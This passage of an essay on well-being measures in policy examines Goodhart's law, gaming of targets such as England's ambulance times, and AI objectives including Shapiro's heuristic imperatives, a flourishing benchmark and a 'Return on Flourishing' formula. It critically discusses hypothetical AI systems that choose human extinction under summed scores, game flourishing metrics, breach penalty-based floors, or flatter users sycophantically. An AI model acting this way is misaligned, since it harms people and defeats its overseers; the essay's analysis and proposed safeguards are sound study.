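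The committee also heard from nearly 350 members of the public. They welcomed the Act's aims once someone had explained them, but most felt that officials ignored their views. They praised work in Swansea and Torfaen as exceptions. This is good evidence of whether people feel involved, but weak evidence of whether the Act changes councils' decisions. Several witnesses, including the previous commissioner, warned that it was hard to trace particular decisions to the Act. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, described a risk of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's language while working against its aims.

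Defenders point out that the Welsh Government planned for 20 years of cultural change, and that Brexit and the pandemic took up much of the first ten. That is a fair reason to be patient about results such as better health in old age. It explains less convincingly why there are so few clear cases of a public body changing its mind, since councils make important decisions every month. The Welsh Government has started to plan an evaluation. Because more public bodies have come under the Act over time, evaluators could compare how budgets changed at bodies that joined with how they changed at bodies whose duties stayed the same.

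The clearest sign that appraisal affects spending in England is that people complain about it, since few people would object to a procedure that everyone ignored. For years, regional leaders argued that the Green Book held back investment outside London and the south-east, and in 2025 HM Treasury accepted that decision makers relied too heavily on benefit-cost ratios. The complaints suggest that the ratios affected who got the money, but they don't show that spending did more good as a result. The rule against cut-offs is too new for its effects to be known. Many people thought that HM Treasury had made too little progress after an earlier review in 2020, so new wording may not be enough to change habits.

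The evidence from Bhutan is the thinnest. A source for an article in The Bhutanese said that the Cabinet had never overturned a policy that went through the Commission. This is weak evidence that the vetting was good, because the prime minister sat on the Commission and would have been overturning a decision he had helped to make. A better test would be how many drafts failed the screening or changed substantially because of it.

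Bhutan later closed the Commission itself. BBS's *Gross National Happiness Commission officially dissolves* (2022) reports that it closed in October 2022 as part of a civil service reorganisation. A former official told The Bhutanese that the government apparently felt so many checks in a small country meant nothing got done. Others feared that ministries would make policy without proper vetting.

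After the Commission closed, nobody was sure how to carry out the national disability policy it had been responsible for, according to BBS's *National Policy for Persons with Disabilities to be harmonised* (2024). A Cabinet office took over the review of that policy and others. The screening tool seems to have survived, since academics cited in Business Bhutan's *The Policy Formulation Process* recommend refining it, but such a tool is easier to ignore when no separate body is responsible for insisting on its use.

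Legal duties can also be repealed. New Zealand made promoting well-being part of the legal purpose of local councils in 2002, removed it in 2012 and restored it in 2019. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to remove it again. A 20-year council plan begun under the 2002 law would have lost and regained this legal basis before it ended.

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes that earlier alternatives to GDP had limited political influence. It finds that measures last where governments build them into budgets and ordinary administration, as in the Netherlands, where parliament receives regular reports on well-being. That is plausible, but the group cites mainly successes. It would need to examine just as closely the countries that built in such measures and later dropped them.

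In Wales, the argument is now about enforcement. The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court when their decisions conflict with the Act. Some health and environmental officials prefer the present cooperative approach, and fear that stricter rules would make organisations concentrate on compliance. Their concern is reasonable, because a council that fears a lawsuit may spend more on paperwork than on prevention. A narrower power would carry less of that risk. When a decision would do lasting harm, the commissioner could require the public body to publish its reasons and the options it rejected, and could go to court only if it refused, so judges would not have to decide what a prosperous or resilient Wales is.

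Wales will soon have a chance to make such a change. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) notes that a new Welsh Government will set new well-being objectives in 2026. The committee has asked ministers to submit by June 2027 draft findings from a rapid review of the Act, so that any changes can take effect before the 2030 election.

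## What happens when the criteria become targets for officials and AI systems

If the commissioner could take Welsh councils to court, councils would work hardest on whatever a judge was likely to check, whether or not it made anyone's life better. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, observing that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

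Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a little too strong, since some targets do improve what they measure. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant made the law more useful by separating four ways in which a target can fail: selection on noise, extreme values, mistaken causes and deliberate gaming, which is the only one that involves dishonesty.

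### Four ways a target can fail

Selection on noise happens whenever somebody picks the best of many uncertain results. Suppose 100 councils run well-being programmes that each raise life satisfaction by 0.1 points, and survey error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On average, the best-looking programme will appear to add about 0.35 points, but a minister who copies it across the country will get 0.1. The overestimate grows with the number of programmes compared, and the best of 10,000 would appear to add about 0.49. The remedy is to test the winner again on new people before believing the figure.

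A measure that tracks welfare over its usual range may stop doing so at extreme values. A hospital ward that lowers its average pain score from 6 to 3 has almost certainly helped its patients, but one that must reach 0 will have to sedate people who would rather be awake to see their families, or give them dangerous doses of opioids.

People mistake correlation for causation when they try to improve welfare by changing an indicator that merely accompanies it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) lists divorce rates among the useful signs of how people's relationships are going. Married people scored higher than divorced people in the Global Flourishing Study. But a government could halve the divorce rate by making divorce expensive, which would trap many people in marriages that make them miserable.

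Gaming a target requires knowing its formula. The earlier household with an undernourished member and a dirt floor only just counted as poor in the global poverty index. An official who has promised to cut the share of people in poverty can pour a thin layer of cement over the floor. The household's score then drops from one third to 5/18, and the whole household is no longer counted as poor, although one member is still undernourished. The official gains nothing by helping a family whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, because that family still counts as poor. Making the full index the target would reward that help, but the official would still have a reason to cement the floor.

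### The eight-minute ambulance

In 2001 the English health service began giving its hospitals, and soon its ambulance services, up to three stars for performance. Managers of services with no stars risked losing their jobs. The main target for ambulances, which dated from 1996, was to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report that some services were still reaching only about 40 per cent in time before the target affected their star ratings. Once it did, even the worst service soon reached nearly 70 per cent.

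Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also had some freedom to decide which emergencies were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. An eye hospital in Bristol met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

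The ambulance target probably did get help to many patients sooner, since altered records are unlikely to explain so large a rise by themselves. But nobody audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Even accurate figures would have been a poor guide to lives saved, because a nine-minute response counted as a failure and a seven-minute response as a success, whether or not the patient survived.

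### Shapiro's heuristic imperatives

An AI system that searches for ways to raise a score can fail in all the same ways, and it can examine far more options than a hospital manager. The choice of what to put in the score therefore matters even more. David Shapiro (2023), in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*, proposed something close to the axiom. His design for an AI agent has six layers, and the top one, which controls the rest, holds a constitution in plain English. It begins with three "heuristic imperatives", or moral rules of thumb:

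- Reduce suffering in the universe.
- Increase prosperity in the universe.
- Increase understanding in the universe.

The GATO Framework project promotes the heuristic imperatives. Its page *Heuristic Imperatives* describes prosperity as the well-being, flourishing and economic growth of all life forms, and understanding as covering knowledge, wisdom and better decisions.

Critics quickly asked what the words meant. In the forum thread *What is a heuristic imperative?*, one of them pointed out that any politician could endorse reducing suffering and increasing prosperity and then do nothing. The reply was that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had a more nuanced grasp of such matters than the people in the discussion. But a language model that can explain several theories of suffering still has to act on one of them when it plans meals for Teresa, the fasting nun.

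A more serious objection is a version of Smart's world-destroyer. A commenter in *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment* describes an outcome in which the AI is prosperous and all-knowing, and there are no people, "hence zero suffering".

Shapiro tries to rule out such single-minded solutions by ranking none of the imperatives above the others, so that each limits the rest. He also chose "reduce" and "increase" over "minimise" and "maximise" to leave room for trade-offs. Scheibling and Rostcheck, who support his approach, say that a model should therefore abandon any plan that serves one aim well at the expense of the others.

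This answers a cruder objection than the commenter's. The empty world in his example does well on all three aims if a machine's prosperity counts. The definition on the GATO page helps, because killing every living thing would be disastrous for the prosperity of life forms. But the definition is not enough if the system adds up its scores for the three aims. Suppose it scores painless extinction, with machines carrying on scientific research, at +100 for suffering, −60 for prosperity and +20 for understanding. The total is +60, so the system would choose extinction. Forbidding any loss on any aim would block this plan, but it would also block vaccines because they make arms sore.

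Asking a system to "reduce" suffering rather than "minimise" it doesn't settle much either. If any reduction is enough, the system has no reason to choose a large reduction over a small one, but if it must always choose the larger reduction, it is minimising suffering even though its instructions say "reduce".

A right not to be killed would block the extinction plan. Shapiro includes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the constitution, but as a secondary framework, and he recommends that the universal principles override it. He argues that putting human needs above those of nature sets people against the world they live in. That is a fair worry about forests and animals, but the override removes the protection when people would need it most.

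The list omits preservation. Its third item is understanding, and although knowledge is itself an enabling condition, a system could increase it while draining an aquifer. An instruction to preserve the conditions of good lives would count directly against extinction, and against many slower losses that don't reduce this year's prosperity. It would still need a minimum that can't be traded away, because if preservation were only a fourth term in the sum, gains in the other three could outweigh it.

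Another commenter on the same thread thought the imperatives were a reasonable starting point for today's AI but "thoroughly insufficient", because even a perfect description of human values in English might not produce good behaviour in every unusual case. That seems right, since a model can repeat an instruction fluently without reliably following it.

### Grading a chatbot's answers

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested how 28 leading language models behave by asking them questions and grading their answers. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations, directed the work. The Flourishing AI Benchmark has 1,229 questions covering VanderWeele's six dimensions of flourishing, from happiness to finances, and a seventh, faith and spirituality. Some questions have a correct answer, and many of these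 come from professional exams and existing AI tests. Others describe a realistic situation and ask for advice.

Other language models grade the advice, each acting as an expert in one dimension. They mark an answer on every dimension they consider relevant, so a reply about a loan may also get marks for character and meaning. A geometric mean combines the scores to penalise models that do badly on any one dimension. The best models scored 72 out of 100. Hilliard and colleagues judged none of the 28 models acceptable on every dimension, and found them weakest on faith, character and meaning. Developers have since replaced most of those models, so the scores describe the AI of mid-2025.

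The geometric mean discourages imbalance without preventing it. A model that scored 72 on all seven dimensions would get 72 overall, and so would one that scored 90 on six and 19 on the seventh. Anyone choosing a chatbot for a school would want to know which of these sets of scores it had.

The seventh dimension, faith, is also open to question. VanderWeele regards religious community, like work and education, as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture, finds that people active in a church tend to flourish more in other respects. This suggests that faith may cause flourishing, which is a reason to study it but not to give it a seventh of the score. Their better argument is that for many believers, communion with God is part of what flourishing means. An atheist can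 reply that it is not part of what flourishing means for her, and the benchmark uses the same dimensions for both.

The largest gap is between giving a good answer and having a good effect. Hilliard and colleagues cite evidence that language models agree with human graders more often than the graders agree with each other. This supports using the models as graders, but the human graders also only read the answers and did not see what anybody did next.

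A 2026 trial shows why that matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that were more or less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). Ruan and colleagues report that people with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with their in-person interactions and more likely to return to the chatbot. Someone who read a single warm, encouraging reply could easily have rated it highly for happiness and relationships, because the harm appeared later, in conversations that didn't involve the chatbot.

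The trial lasted only three weeks and relied on participants' own reports of their satisfaction with other people. Although one group used no AI, the main results compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, so they are clearer evidence about the effects of flattery than about the effects of chatbots. Ruan and colleagues want more trials in which some participants abstain from AI. Researchers could use the same method to test the benchmark, giving one group a model that scored 72 and another a model that scored 50, then comparing how well the two groups' lives were going after a year. If they found no difference, developers would have little reason to pursue the higher score.

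### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues would have employers and governments judge AI systems by such effects when deciding whether to adopt them. They propose six dimensions of flourishing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Because surveys are slow and expensive, they would combine survey results with figures that organisations already collect, such as sickness absence. They warn that such figures are ambiguous, since greater use of support services could mean that people are getting worse or that help has become easier to find.

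They first add up flourishing across people, with weights that can favour the worse off:

F = ω₁F₁ + ω₂F₂ + … + ωₙFₙ

They then write the total as a sum across dimensions, where the weights add up to 1 and represent society's priorities:

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

Return on Flourishing, or RoF, is the change in F divided by the resources invested, C:

RoF = (F at the end − F at the start) ÷ C

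The authors promise that gains in one dimension will not conceal serious losses in another. Their weighted sum cannot keep that promise. Suppose a company spends £4 million on an AI system that changes its workers' scores as follows:

| PW | EW | FW | RW | SW | PLW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | +4 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With equal weights, F rises by 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, and RoF is positive, at about 0.08 points per £1 million. The workers are richer but much lonelier. If the other five dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the result is negative only if relationships carry more than about 26 per cent of the total weight. If the financial gain were 8 instead of 4, they would have to carry more than 40 per cent. No fixed set of weights rules out every such exchange, unless it gives no weight to the dimensions that gain.

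The protection comes from rules that Ruan and colleagues place outside the equations. An organisation should ordinarily approve or expand a system only if all five of these conditions hold:

1. RoF is positive compared with what would otherwise have happened.
2. No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the system substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
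4. The result survives reasonable changes in weights, measures and time horizons.
5. No feasible alternative would do better.

These rules set minimums and use a sum only above them, which works much better than using the sum alone. Ruan and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary firm that introduces AI into 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security, contact with their teams and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the rules the firm has to redesign the system, for example by guaranteeing retraining and sharing the gains, and then test it again.

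The equations have two other faults that are easy to repair. The formula for RoF compares F before and after, and leaves out the condition about what would otherwise have happened. If a recession would have lowered F by 0.3 and the new system limits the fall to 0.1, the system has done good, yet its RoF is negative. The formula should therefore replace F at the start with F without the system, which the paper's imaginary firm estimates by introducing the AI in some units later than in others. Dividing by cost also favours small projects. A £1,000 leaflet that adds 2 units of flourishing has twice the RoF of a £1 million clinic that adds 1,000, so an organisation with £1 million to spend should look at the total gain as well as the ratio.

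The riskiest equation is the one for AI systems themselves. The authors suggest that a system that now maximises profit or engagement (Π) could maximise a combination instead:

R = αΠ + βF

They expect β to approach 1 as machines come to do most economically valuable work, so that flourishing dominates. Flourishing would dominate only if α also shrank, because with both at 1 a system could still accept any loss of flourishing for a large enough profit. A more basic problem is that R contains none of the five conditions. A system that maximised R would accept the loneliness of the workers in the table, and could raise F by discouraging people from reporting sick, since F includes the sickness figures.

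Ruan and colleagues warn that RoF is not a "ready-made universal reward function" and that nobody has yet calibrated or validated it. They say it should help people decide, and that maximising it should never override rights or excuse unacceptable harm. This warning is right, but it is hard to reconcile with their proposal to embed flourishing directly in the objectives of AI systems. In a companion paper, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) is more cautious. She leaves out equations until people have settled who benefits, which losses no gain can offset and who may legitimately decide. That order is better because an equation can make an open question look settled.

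### Who chooses the aims

Somebody has to choose the dimensions for both the benchmark and RoF. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want users and communities to do much of the choosing. The researchers come from several universities and from AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They observe that most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has focused on preventing harm, which they compare to Popper's emphasis on pain over happiness. A model can pass a long list of safety tests and still flatter its users, waste their time or leave them less able to think for themselves. Developers who fix such faults one at a time often discover them only after someone has been hurt.

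They therefore propose that AI systems should remain safe and also actively support human and ecological flourishing. They favour plural aims partly because people in different cultures and at different stages of life need different things to live well, even if health and friendship matter nearly everywhere. Another reason is that a single company that defined the good life for a billion users would have enormous political power over them. They want many legitimate centres of oversight, with communities able to adapt systems to their own values.

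Laukkonen and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection of paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. A system designed to make people flourish could carry hidden assumptions about how to live, push everyone towards the same few values and present this as kindness. In response, they distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". For example, a man who wants to drink less may authorise an assistant to remind him of that on Friday evenings, but the company that makes the assistant may not decide for him that he drinks too much. People who prefer a system that simply follows instructions should be able to have one.

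This works well for Teresa. An assistant she directs would help her keep her fasts and could still tell her plainly if they were damaging her hip, whereas one that tried to raise her health score would nag her to eat.

Consent is weaker evidence when the assistant changes what its user wants. Ruan notes that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create. The people in the sycophancy trial who kept going back to their chatbots were, in one sense, choosing them. Consent is better evidence if people give it before they become attached, renew it from time to time and can leave without losing anything important, and somebody other than the assistant should ask for it.

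Letting users set the aims also suits promoting flourishing better than it suits reducing suffering or preserving enabling conditions. Learning the cello or joining a convent is mostly a person's own business, unlike pumping an aquifer dry or ignoring the suffering of hens. Laukkonen and colleagues keep safety as a separate condition, which rules out the worst requests. But thousands of communities, each choosing reasonably by its own values, could together ruin a climate that none of them is responsible for, so preservation needs some rules that individual users cannot change.

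### Safeguards

The simplest protection against a bad target is a measure that nobody gets rewarded for. A council that pays a therapy provider for every day of severe suffering it averts should also have independent interviewers ask a random sample of patients, including those who dropped out, about their lives. If the number of severe days falls by 40 per cent and life satisfaction does not change, somebody should find out why. With AI systems, an outside tester can keep some questions private and follow some users for months. The developer must not use those results to choose its next model, or they become part of the target and the tester needs new measures.

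Audits catch what a second measure misses, and they need not be large. If an ambulance service claims to arrive on time for 98 per cent of urgent calls and an auditor finds that it did so in 90 per cent of 400 randomly chosen records, the true figure is very probably between 87 and 93 per cent. The auditor should compare the records with a source that the service cannot edit, such as telephone logs, and should also check calls that the service classed as less urgent, which the target does not cover. The equivalent in Bristol would have been to check the follow-up appointments.

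Floors should be kept out of the score. If a system loses 1,000 points for breaching a floor, it will breach the floor for a gain of 1,001. It is safer to deny the system the ability to breach it. For example, a system that manages a town's water can recommend a pumping rate while a separate control, which it cannot alter, keeps the pumps below the limit. Floors can also be gamed. An official who has promised every household 50 litres of water a day could deliver it at three in the morning, so the people a floor protects need somewhere to complain.

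Every target should lapse on a set date unless someone renews it. Five years is a reasonable period for a public indicator, but an AI system that millions of people use may need a review every few months, and sooner if the target and the independent measure start to diverge. People judged by a target should give evidence to the review but should not choose the new measure. The reviewers should publish the old and new figures side by side for at least a year, because otherwise a minister could hide bad results by changing the indicator.
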